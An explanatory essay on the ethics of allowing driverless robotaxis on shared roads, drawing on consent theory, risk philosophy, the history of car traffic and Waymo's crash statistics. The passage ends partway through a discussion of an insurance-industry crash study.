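# Public support and the ethics of putting driverless cars on roads shared with people who have not agreed to the risk

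## The decision and the people it exposes to risk

Software drives a driverless car, with no human ready to take over. Several thousand of these cars carry paying passengers in American cities, and a public body (a city, a legislature, a regulator) has to decide whether to allow, restrict or refuse them on roads that everyone uses. In October 2025, an editor from the news site TechCrunch interviewed Tekedra Mawakana on a San Francisco stage. Mawakana is co-chief executive of Waymo, the Alphabet company with the largest such service in the United States. The editor asked whether society would accept a fatal crash caused by a self-driving car if such cars reduced traffic deaths overall. "I think that society will," Mawakana answered, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She added that Waymo's staff talk about such a crash as a matter of "when" and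 plan for it.

### Three claims in one answer

That answer can carry three claims, and each needs a different kind of support.

Read literally, it is a forecast that a robotaxi, a car for hire with nobody at the wheel, will one day kill somebody, and that the public will tolerate the death and the service will carry on. Events could prove it wrong but have hardly tested it yet. Reyes Law, a law firm that reviewed the records, counted three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026 and found nothing to establish that a Waymo had caused a death. In the first, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that nobody was blaming the Waymo. In Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit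 by car* (2026). A mild public reaction to crashes like these would be weak evidence of how people would react to one where the software made the mistake.

Some people hear a second claim, that the deaths avoided justify the death caused. The editor had partly suggested this by supposing in the question that total deaths fall, and it soon appeared in accounts of the answer. According to the summary at the top of Slashdot's *Society Will Accept a Death Caused By a Robotaxi, Waymo Co-CEO Says*, the public will accept the crash "as part of the broader tradeoff for safer roads overall". Mawakana's quoted words mention no tradeoff, though she seems to believe something close to this claim. In a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) published, she called 1.2 million deaths on the world's roads "unacceptable" and said that Waymo's safety record changes the question from what is safe enough to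 "whether or not saving lives is urgent". The claim depends on crash statistics and on the moral premise that the total number of deaths is the right thing to judge by.

The last claim is that society's acceptance of the death makes it right to have imposed the risk. Mawakana did not say this, and some of what she did say is in tension with it. She wants society to hold companies to "a high enough bar on safety", and she thinks a company that hides its record has not done what it must to "earn the right to make the roads safer". Still, a forecast that society will accept a death is easily mistaken for permission to impose the risk, because the word "accept" can refer to either tolerating something or permitting it.

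Acceptance of a risk means that people put up with it, while acceptability means that someone can justify it to the people who bear it. Mawakana's complaint about road deaths depends on this difference. People keep driving despite the deaths that human drivers cause every day, so they accept those deaths, yet she calls them unacceptable. If tolerating deaths were enough to justify them, she would have no case against human drivers. By the same reasoning, public tolerance can't justify the deaths that her own company's cars cause.

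The public can also refuse something that could be justified to it. In *Self-Driving Vehicles*, Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021) warn that a low tolerance for crashes by driverless vehicles may delay systems that would substantially reduce road risks. Societal buy-in, meaning broad public support whether shown in polls, use, votes or the absence of protest, is therefore evidence about acceptance, but establishing acceptability takes further argument.

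### What counts as driverless

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all of the driving, within set conditions, with no human ready to take over. Driver assistance can look much the same to people on the pavement, but a human driver stays in charge.

A death in October 2026 shows why the difference matters. A Tesla reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode struck and killed a 71-year-old man who was trying to cross a freeway on foot in Vallejo, California, at about 2:30 a.m. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) reports that dashcam footage showed the car braking and steering left to avoid him, but still travelling at 70 miles per hour when it hit him. Tesla maintains that a driver must remain in control at all times when using the feature. The police could therefore question the 26-year-old driver, and the county's prosecutor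 could still charge him if investigators find him responsible, whereas a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat. A regulator who counts the Vallejo death against robotaxis, or counts robotaxis' miles in favour of Tesla's driver assistance, is confusing two different products.

Driverless cars still rely on people. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars about four times for every 100 rides in California between July and September 2026, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). These workers can make mistakes. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport crashes, describes a case in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, when a Waymo prompted a remote worker in Michigan for an answer while a school bus stood with its stop arms out. The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Six vehicles passed it in all, and nobody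 crashed. The failure seems to have been partly human, which is one reason to consider the whole service, including its staff, when deciding whether to permit it.

Most driverless cars belong to companies that sell rides. Early in 2026 Fox News reported that consumers could not buy Level 4 cars, which do all of the driving within set conditions. But by December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, Tesla was selling its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, to private owners, though Elon Musk said that sales were slow. A city that thinks it is licensing only a taxi fleet may also be allowing private driverless cars, unless it words the permission narrowly.

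### Where the cars run, and who has let them

Waymo's American service is growing quickly. Around May 2026 it had about 3,000 cars in 11 cities, according to Vital City's *Where's Waymo?*. By October it had roughly 4,000 in 15 cities across eight states and gave more than half a million paid rides a week, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). The same article relays a report that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year after that. Electrek puts its service area at more than 1,400 square miles. Uber and the Hyundai-backed company Motional also took the safety drivers out of their Las Vegas robotaxis at the start of December. Abroad, Waymo is testing in London and Tokyo, and in August it announced plans to map and test in Germany with specialist drivers at the wheel, as Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to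 launch in Germany* (2026) reported.

How quickly a fleet can grow matters to the decision because a permission that looks modest when a regulator grants it may cover a much larger fleet a year later. Even if the risk of death per mile stays the same, cars that cause no deaths in a year of small trials can cause several in a year of mass service.

Public bodies have made very different decisions about driverless cars. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* that California's regulator approved a large expansion in August 2026, allowing Waymo to offer rides in those two cities and across more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles. The approval covers 18 counties. New York let Waymo test eight cars with safety drivers aboard, under permits that expired on 31 March 2026. According to Vital City, New York, Massachusetts and New Jersey still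 require a safety operator in the driver's seat, which amounts to refusing driverless service. Some other states have no statute on the subject, which leaves companies there without a decision either way.

A public body can allow driverless cars but limit their hours, streets, speeds or numbers. After Waymos repeatedly passed stopped school buses, the Austin school district asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while buses were loading and unloading, according to The Robot Report. That request would leave most of the service running and protect children when the district thought the cars were most dangerous to them.

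### Who bears the risk

Riders bear some of the risk. They have at least opened an app and got in, although in several cities Waymo now offers accounts to teenagers from 13, linked to a parent or guardian's account. Everyone else on the road also bears some of the risk, including people in other cars. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are called vulnerable road users because they have no car body to protect them when something hits them. A Waymo hit a cyclist in San Francisco in February 2024. In January 2026, another hit a child on foot in Santa Monica, California, who reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB.

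A non-consenting road user is anyone who is exposed to risk from a driverless car without having chosen to ride in it or agreed to its presence. The term describes a person's situation on the road at a given time, so someone who rides in a driverless car on Monday can be a non-consenting pedestrian on Tuesday.

Driverless cars often carry no rider. Companies call miles with no human driver or safety operator in the vehicle "rider-only miles," a slightly misleading name because it includes miles driven by empty cars. Hubbard reports that 47.9 percent of the 33.3 million miles Waymo drove in California between July and September 2026 had no rider aboard. On those roughly 16 million miles, only people outside the car were at risk of injury. Some of those miles still served a rider, because a car has to get to the person who called it.

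Philosophers call an action a risk imposition if it exposes another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A robotaxi that passes a cyclist without incident has still exposed the cyclist to a small risk. Analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. If 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, for example, the expected number of deaths is one. Human drivers impose risks too, so a city that refuses driverless cars leaves the existing pattern of risk in place.

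Suppose that human drivers in a city of a million people kill 20 people a year, and that driverless cars in their place would kill 5. Beforehand, the people in both groups are statistical victims, which means that we can predict how many will die but not who. Once the driverless cars have killed five people, those five are identified victims, whose names and families are known. The people the cars saved are never identified, because nobody can tell who would have died.

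The five also need not be among the original twenty. A cyclist whom the software fails to recognise might have been safe among human drivers. If all five would have lived if people had still been driving, the cars have saved twenty people and killed five others. The total is the same as if the cars had simply saved fifteen, so the difference won't matter to anyone who cares only about the total, though it may matter a great deal to the families of the five.

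Two readers argued over a similar question in the comments on Slashdot's post. One wrote that a dead child's parents would find little comfort in the safety of other children. Another replied that the same is true when a child suffers a rare side effect from a vaccine, and that vaccination programmes are still a good idea. Both have a point, the first about an identified victim and the second about statistical ones. A public body has to consider both kinds of victim, because it makes the rule before a death and has to defend it afterwards.

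Deciding whether to allow driverless cars on public roads differs from the trolley problem, where much of the public discussion of self-driving ethics begins. There, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the car version, software must choose between, for example, a child in the road and the passenger. Lundgren and colleagues call the usual focus on such improbable dilemmas "extremely narrow". The bystander knows exactly who will die, has seconds to act and cannot ask anybody. A regulator works with small probabilities across a whole population, has months to gather evidence and hear objections, and can attach conditions or withdraw permission later. A company could program its cars to handle every trolley case perfectly and still have no right to put them on the road. The choice of whom to hit matters to the regulator's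 decision mainly as one part of how the cars spread risk among people.

### What a decision-maker has to answer

The order of the questions matters somewhat. If everyone on the road had agreed to the cars, many of the others would be less pressing, and if the cars did not reduce harm, there would be little need to ask when their benefits justify a few deaths.

1. Have the people who will share the road with the cars agreed to the risk? If not, can anything stand in for their agreement?
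2. Will the cars reduce deaths and injuries in total, and how sure can anyone be?
3. Who gains and who loses? Total deaths could fall while deaths among cyclists rise.
4. If some people do lose, can many small gains to others outweigh a few deaths?
5. How safe must the cars be before they start, and how many people will human drivers kill while a city waits?
6. What does public support or opposition show, and can it justify a decision by itself?
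7. Who may decide, and by what procedure, so that even people who disagree have a reason to accept the decision's authority? (This quality is legitimacy.)
8. When a car with an empty driver's seat kills someone, who answers for it, and what do they owe the family?

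## Whether other road users have consented

An act that would otherwise wrong someone can be permissible if they consent to it. Cutting a person open is normally assault, but a surgeon may do it to a patient who has agreed to the operation. If everyone who shares a street with robotaxis had agreed to the danger, a city that allowed them would have much less to justify.

A woman who never rides in robotaxis may still walk to work through a neighbourhood where they run. Her agreement to the risk would count only if she knew roughly what the risk was, had a real alternative to accepting it, and could refuse in a way that other people would recognise as a refusal.

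### Four ways she might have agreed

She could have given express consent, by saying yes or signing something. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes an experiment in which pedestrians did this. Volunteers signed consent forms under a university's ethics policy, then made 20 crossings around a self-driving vehicle. They were free to decline, and they knew that the experimenters would abort a crossing if it became unsafe. The vehicle's firmware limited it to 0.2 metres per second. The woman has signed nothing, and a robotaxi passing her at 25 miles per hour is moving more than fifty times as fast as the test vehicle.

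The woman probably doesn't give tacit consent just by using the road. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a person tacitly consents to a government merely by travelling on its highways. David Hume replied that we might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Hume's reply applies well here, because the woman can avoid the street only by staying at home or taking long detours around a service area that may cover the whole city. Tacit consent makes more sense for an ice hockey player, who can skip the game. The woman also has no way to refuse, because if walking down the street counts as consent, nothing she does on it can count as refusal.

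Other road users may not know enough about the risk to consent to it. They have probably noticed the cars, but that tells them little about how likely one is to hit them. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point out that informed consent requires an accurate perception of the risk, and that perceptions differ across society. They cite a Singaporean study in which people with high incomes and homes in the city, who were more likely to benefit from driverless cars, were also more willing to accept the risks.

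Hypothetical consent is the agreement the woman would have given if somebody had asked her under fair conditions. Doctors rely on something similar when they operate on an unconscious patient, but she is awake and nobody has asked her. It's also hard to know what she would say. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) notes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that people follow different rules when they decide under uncertainty, and that nobody has shown how they would reach a consensus. In the imaginary city of a million people, where driverless cars cut road deaths from 20 a year to 5, someone who goes by the odds would say yes at once. Someone who distrusts the estimate, or who fears a fault that appears in every car on the same day, might reasonably say no. At most, hypothetical consent gives us an argument that she has good reason to accept the cars, even though she hasn't agreed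 to them. Contractualist theories use it this way, and the argument may be right.

The last possibility is consent through elected representatives. This requires that road users can vote, and that the people they elect control the decision and understand the risk. An adult citizen living in San Francisco can vote, but a state regulator approved Waymo's expansion in California, so her choice of mayor had little effect on the decision. The child whom a Waymo hit in Santa Monica could not vote. Even a well-informed voter can oppose the cars, lose, and still have to share the street with them. "Consent" seems like the wrong word for this, because even if a legislature has the authority to bind people who disagree with it, using that authority does not mean they have agreed.

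### If everyone could refuse

So the woman has not consented in any way that meets all three conditions. But as Menon and Alexander observe, nobody explicitly consented to the risk from human drivers either. If her lack of consent meant that the city must keep robotaxis off her street, the city would have to keep every other car off it too.

The veto problem is that if an action that endangers people needs the actual consent of each of them, any one of them can block it. In Hansson's example, you could stop me from driving in your town, and I could stop you from heating your house with coal because the smoke endangers my health. Everyone would block everyone else, which he calls "a society of stalemates".

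The lack of consent is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer human drivers to software. Menon and Alexander add that driverless cars may move risk from some people to others even while total risk falls, and that any such transfer raises the question of consent again. That seems right, because a cyclist put in more danger has a complaint that one made safer does not, even though neither consented.

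Philosophers who believe in a right against risk have tried to keep it from forbidding almost all ordinary activity. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two proposals. One counts a risk as a violation only above some threshold, and the other allows people to infringe the right as long as they compensate. The article finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that this paralysis seems fatal to such a right unless somebody can say where the threshold lies.

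It is hard to say where the limit should be. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a limit of concern are a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death. In the imaginary city, driverless cars kill 5 people per million each year, which is below the looser limit and above the stricter one. Over an 80-year life, the same risk adds up to about 1 in 2,500, far above both. Whether the risk is over the limit depends on which limit we pick and how many years we count, and the idea of a right doesn't settle either choice. Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, made a similar objection in the 1970s. He argued that a tradition that treats stealing a penny as a violation of rights has no minimum size of harm, so it can hardly justify a minimum probability.

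### Nozick on paying for risk

Nozick thought rights were very strict but did not want them to forbid ordinary life, so he still needed an answer. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he considered three ways a society could treat an act that might violate somebody's rights. It could forbid the act, permit it if the person who does it compensates anyone harmed, or permit it if that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk, harmed or not.

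Paying everyone exposed would at least give the woman something for her risk. Suppose that $100 is a fair price for a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. The operators of robotaxis that kill 5 people per million each year would then owe every resident $50 a year, or $50 million across the city. Human drivers, who kill 20 per million, would owe four times as much, so the scheme would favour robotaxis if they were that much safer. But if residents set their own prices, any one of them could ask for a billion dollars, which would give her a veto again. If the city sets the price, the woman is paid for a risk she still hasn't agreed to.

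Compensating only those who are harmed is simpler, and closer to what courts do. It works well for a dented door but badly for a death, because no payment can compensate the pedestrian who died. Nozick also objected that it ignores fear. If people may break each other's arms as long as they pay afterwards, everyone lives in fear, and nobody compensates those who are never hurt. He took this as a reason to forbid some acts outright. How far this counts against robotaxis depends on how much people fear them, which may change as people get used to the cars.

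Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity may owe compensation to those they stop. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains his main case, private justice, in which a dominant protective agency may stop others from enforcing their own rights, because the risk of open conflict endangers everyone nearby, but must compensate them. He applied the same idea to people with epilepsy who are forbidden to drive, since they lose something that most people rely on. On this view, a city that refused robotaxis would probably owe Waymo nothing, because running a taxi fleet is not a normal part of people's lives. A blind resident who had hoped to travel alone has a better claim, though it isn't clear that Nozick's principle covers the loss of something she never had.

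### Hansson on fair systems of risk

Hansson begins by proposing that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. He then looks for what could override this right by trying out a rule, finding the fault in it and revising it.

Hansson justifies the risks of traffic as an exchange in which you and I may each endanger the other by driving, and both of us are better off. He turns to exchange because of problems with two other rules. Allowing any risk whose total benefits are greater would let a factory endanger its neighbours for the profit of people who live far away, which Hansson finds implausible. Requiring the benefit to go to the person at risk would stop almost all traffic, because a resident of Stockholm gains nothing from strangers being allowed to drive there.

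People can exchange different kinds of risks and benefits. A factory that makes something only I use might endanger you, while another that makes something only you use endangers me. Hansson therefore allows a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Such a system could still be unfair. He imagines a society where one class lives in safety while another does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final rule therefore also requires the system to be equitable, giving each person a fair share of its advantages.

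For robotaxis, this means that a city has to justify the risk to the woman herself, and a fall in total deaths isn't enough. She could reasonably be satisfied if the cars make her own walk safer, or if she gains in another way, such as cheaper transport for a relative she would otherwise have to drive. The city doesn't need her signed consent, and a neighbour can't block the cars just because he dislikes them.

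The rule is vague about what counts as the "system" and what "advantage" is measured against. If the system is road traffic as a whole, a pedestrian may benefit from robotaxis that replace worse drivers, but if it is one company's service, she gets little from it unless she rides. Robotaxis may also be a gain for her compared with today's traffic but a loss compared with a street that has few cars of any kind. Today's traffic seems like the right baseline for a regulator that can only grant or refuse a permit. That baseline is harder to justify for a city council that could also widen the pavements or lower the speed limit.

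Hansson adds that a fair system overrides the right without cancelling it. So even when a city is justified in exposing someone to robotaxis, that person may still have a claim to something in return, such as further efforts to reduce the risk.

### Risks that people impose on each other

Ordinary driving seems fair partly because drivers endanger one another about equally. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the American legal scholar George Fletcher built a theory of accident law on this idea. He argued that injured people have a right to recover damages when the injury comes from a nonreciprocal risk, meaning one greater in degree and different in order from any risk they imposed in return. Two aircraft flying near each other impose reciprocal risks of collision, but an aircraft flying over a house imposes a nonreciprocal risk because the homeowner poses no danger to the pilot.

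He tested the theory on old cases. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s, water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. The scholar Fletcher, who has no connection with the case, thought the result would have been different in textile country, where many people kept dams and reservoirs and so endangered each other.

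This rests on a principle of equal security, which gives everyone the right to as much safety as is compatible with the same safety for everyone else. Fletcher (1986) later described the principle as Kantian, in contrast to the utilitarian standard of reasonableness. The principle does not imply a ban. He wrote that society may need some people to bear more than their share of risk, but that it should then compensate those who are injured. If robotaxis were found to impose a nonreciprocal risk, that would therefore be a reason to make the company pay for injuries even when nobody can show that it was careless.

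A company fleet clearly breaks the reciprocity among drivers in one way, because a human driver who makes a mistake may die of it, while a company can't be injured in a crash. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no rider aboard. On those miles, the company's car could kill a human driver, but the driver could only damage the company's property. With a rider inside, people in both vehicles are at risk, although the rider has no say in how the car drives.

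But Fletcher's test also concerns the amount of risk. If robotaxis crash less than human drivers do, those drivers expose robotaxi riders to more danger than the robotaxis impose on them, and it would be odd for them to complain of unequal treatment. So whether the risk is reciprocal among people in cars seems to depend partly on crash rates and partly on how many robotaxis are empty. A fleet may also look less unusual as it grows, as a reservoir does in textile country. Being common doesn't make a risk mutual, though, since the neighbours of a company that owned every reservoir in the valley would be no less exposed.

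Pedestrians and drivers probably never imposed reciprocal risks on each other. Fletcher describes normal driving as reciprocal among people who drive normally, and a pedestrian is not driving. She is more like the homeowner under the flight path, since she can dent a car or make it swerve but is very unlikely to kill anyone inside it. Many pedestrians drive at other times, so risks may even out somewhat over a lifetime, but this doesn't help children or people who can't drive or can't afford a car. If robotaxis replaced human driving, they would end even this rough exchange, because the companies would impose all the driving risk that residents now impose on each other.

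Reciprocity is also limited as a moral standard. Fletcher accepts that careless driving may be reciprocal among careless drivers. Two drunk drivers on the same road endanger each other equally, but both are still acting wrongly. Fletcher was asking who should pay after an accident, and reciprocity works fairly well for that purpose. A regulator deciding whether to allow a risk also has to know how large it is and whether anyone could easily reduce it.

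### How cars got the streets

The history of how cars got onto public roads makes it hard to believe that we have agreed to share streets with dangerous machines. People often defend new road risks by arguing that we accept human drivers and so have already agreed.

Before 1920, Americans on foot crossed city streets wherever they liked, and their children played there. The historian Peter Norton shows in *Street Rivals* (2007) that judges mostly defended them. One in Chicago ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists". In 1923, a New York traffic judge explained that driving was a privilege the state could limit or withdraw (Norton, *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*). Meanwhile, traffic deaths rose, and probably totaled well over 210,000 in the United States between 1920 and 1929. About three in four of the people killed in cities were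 pedestrians. Half of those pedestrians were under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*.

In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a device that would cut the engine at 25 miles per hour. The local car industry paid for a large campaign against it. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* reports that 14,012 people voted for the measure and 92,427 against. At least 27,988 of the signers must have changed their minds or not voted.

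Norton argues that this fight taught the industry to change what people thought a street was for. Car clubs and dealers promoted the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for a country person lost in the city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling pedestrians they were jaywalking. In a New York safety parade, a slow Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. By 1930 most Americans agreed, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for cars.

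Norton concludes that the change was not "the choice of a democratic majority". The Cincinnati vote is some evidence against him, since a large majority there rejected a limit on cars, although one side had much more money. But that was a single city's vote on a single device. Nobody asked Americans whether they would give up the street in exchange for motor traffic. Those alive today were born after it had happened, and their getting used to it shows that they accept it, but not that they consented to it.

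Ordinary driving is therefore a poor precedent for consent to robotaxis. Drivers and pedestrians never had an agreement about sharing the road, so opponents can't cite one to keep robotaxis out either. The history is more useful as a warning that permission for a new kind of vehicle can come to include new duties for people on foot, as it did with cars. A city that admits robotaxis could decide at the start that pedestrians won't have to change how they walk to suit the software.

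### The comparison with medical research

Oxford University Press' *Autonomous Cars as Social Experiment?*, a case study for students, describes driverless cars on public roads as an experiment "that few of us have consented to join". If it is an experiment, the rules for experiments on people might apply. Jason Millar and Caitlin Heppner of the University of Ottawa think some of them should. They point out that even during the worst of the pandemic, we expected companies to test vaccines before releasing them widely, yet we let companies test dangerous software on people who don't know they are part of a test.

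Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, borrow three rules from medicine:

- **Informed consent.** Testers should tell people that they are subjects of an experiment, explain its purpose and risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out.
- **Standard of care.** Testers should not take away protection that already works. Uber broke this rule when it switched off the factory emergency braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.
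- **Adverse event reporting.** Companies should report the harms their tests cause, and could have to stop if those harms pass an agreed limit.

A regulator could enforce the rules on standard of care and reporting without asking pedestrians for anything, but informed consent is much harder to enforce. Millar and Heppner leave open how to apply their principles, and it is hard to see how the woman on her way to work could opt out. A company could help her avoid the cars by putting up signs and publishing its routes and hours, if she has another way to go, but telling her about the cars does not obtain her consent.

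In *Self-driving cars*, published in Fortune, Handel and Johnson (2015) proposed review boards like those that approve medical studies. The law would require each company to have one, with members drawn from the public, government, law and ethics as well as the company. Such a board could catch a reckless test plan, but it couldn't consent for anybody. In medicine, a board's approval is normally in addition to the patient's own consent. Each board's independence would also be a concern because it would be attached to the company it reviews.

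*Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing data from driverless cars, accepts that individual consent is infeasible on a street and models a substitute on the American rule for emergency research. That rule lets doctors try a treatment on patients who cannot agree, such as people in cardiac arrest, but requires researchers to consult the communities involved and publish information about the study. The paper argues that a community can give informed consent only if companies share their data with it.

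This is the most practical of the medical proposals, and the demand for data is hard to dispute. But the parallel is weaker than it looks, because the emergency rule also requires that the patient stand to benefit directly. A person in cardiac arrest is already dying, while the woman is healthy and only wants to cross the road. She already faces danger from human drivers, so a robotaxi safer than they are might benefit her directly, but in an early test nobody yet knows whether it is safer. Consulting a community also does not mean that it has agreed, since a company could hear objections at every public meeting and still start driving.

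People also use drug trials to argue about whether robotaxis should expand or stop. In December 2025, the security writer Bruce Schneier presented two such arguments in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. A neurosurgeon wrote in The New York Times that researchers end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and that driverless cars have reached that point. Someone who co-wrote a book on driverless cars replied, in effect, that regulators would surely have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. Several of Schneier's readers pointed out that people die in many drug trials, and that what matters is whether more die with the drug than without it.

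The neurosurgeon's argument has a gap too. People in a drug trial have agreed to take part, and when a trial ends early because the drug works, doctors offer it to patients, who can still turn it down. Pedestrians have not agreed to share the road with robotaxis and have no chance to refuse. A closer medical parallel might be adding fluoride to a city's water, which reaches everyone whether they want it or not. Many cities do this and defend it as a public decision about health, without claiming that each resident has consented.

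### Testing and established service

The comparison with research is strongest while a company is testing. A test is meant to find out something nobody knows yet, often including how dangerous the car is, and the company gets most of the benefit while strangers share the risk. It makes sense to demand slow speeds, safety drivers, published results and a rule for when to stop during testing. New York's permits for Waymo's small, supervised trial resembled this approach.

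A driverless service with a long record in one city may have risks that are well known and lower than those of human drivers. Treating its every trip as an experiment would then hold it to a standard that we apply to nobody else on the road.

Companies can easily blur the line between the two, and they have reasons to do so. Millar and Heppner note that Tesla had kept its driver assistance features in "beta", the software industry's word for unfinished, for years while customers used them on public roads. A robotaxi company can also have driven millions of miles in one city and almost none in the snow of another, or it can send new software to its whole fleet overnight. The legal position is also uncertain. *Mutual Benefit* says that people who encounter the cars may or may not count as "human subjects" under the Common Rule, the main American regulation on research with people.

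A sensible test is whether the risk is already known for this software, on these roads, in this weather, regardless of what the company calls the driving. If the risk isn't known, the driving is partly an experiment on people nearby, even when the car is carrying a paying customer.

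## Estimating the effect on deaths and injuries

Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough data for outsiders to work out how often its driverless cars crash. Waymo reports that these cars drove 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crash rate with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads.

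| Type of crash | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo | 1.06 | 0.05 | 95% lower |

Crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists were also much rarer. All of these percentages depend on decisions about what to count and what to compare it with.

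### How the comparison works

For years, American companies had to report almost any contact involving a driverless car to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Human drivers report far fewer of their crashes. NHTSA estimates that 60 percent of crashes that only damage property, and 32 percent of those that injure someone, go unreported to the police. Comparing every Waymo scrape with only the human crashes in police records would therefore make the cars look far worse than they are.

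Waymo therefore leaves out minor crashes and counts those that injured someone or set off an airbag. For the most serious category, it requests the police report and counts the crash if the officer recorded a death or an incapacitating injury.

The benchmark for injuries of any severity also has to allow for human crashes missing from police files. By a national estimate, police miss 32 injury crashes for every 68 they record, so the recorded rate has to go up by about 47 percent. That estimate could be wrong for a particular city, but even without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

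The benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeway driving. Waymo then weights it by where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each, so the city's average is four. A fleet that does 80 percent of its driving in the centre faces more danger than average, so its benchmark should be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2.

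The comparison also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, both have crashed, but a police summary may list one crash. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure understates the human rate by about 40 percent.

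Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. This spares the company from judging its own conduct, but it also adds many crashes to the count. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos caused an injury or set off an airbag between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light.

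The crash counts probably favor Waymo because they leave out crashes in which nothing touched its car. In October 2025, for example, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

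Nothing touched the Waymo, so the comparison would exclude this crash even if it had happened on an ordinary street. Police records also leave out untouched vehicles, so the same rule nominally applies to human drivers. But Understanding AI found that most of Waymo's likely mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long, and a car that does this can cause crashes without being touched.

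### Three serious crashes where people would have had fifty

The figures for serious injuries are based on very few crashes. Through March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles. The benchmark for human drivers was 0.23 crashes per million miles that seriously injured or killed someone, so over that distance we would expect them to have 220.6 × 0.23, or about 50.7, such crashes. Waymo's rate was 94.05 percent lower, which works out to three crashes.

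With only three crashes, luck could matter a great deal. The usual way to allow for it is a 95 percent confidence interval. Waymo uses the exact Poisson method, which treats crashes as rare events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. The method looks for the highest and lowest averages that are reasonably compatible with seeing three crashes:

- If the true average over this distance were 8.77, three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. That is the upper limit.
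- If the true average were 0.62, three or more would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. That is the lower limit.

Dividing both limits by 50.7 gives 1.2 percent and 17.3 percent of the human rate, so the cars had between 83 and 99 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. Luck alone would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

By the end of June, Waymo had driven another 50 million miles and its total still works out at three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The total may still rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time. If five of the unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the March total would be eight, and the same method would give a reduction of between 69 and 93 percent.

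### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, used a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. It excluded duplicates, incidents off public roads, and incidents where a human was driving or there was no actual crash. This left 736.

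The IIHS researchers then read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They judged that 22 percent of the crashes might have been reported. Of these, 64 involved Waymos with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding them to the human total, while the IIHS researchers removed driverless crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported.

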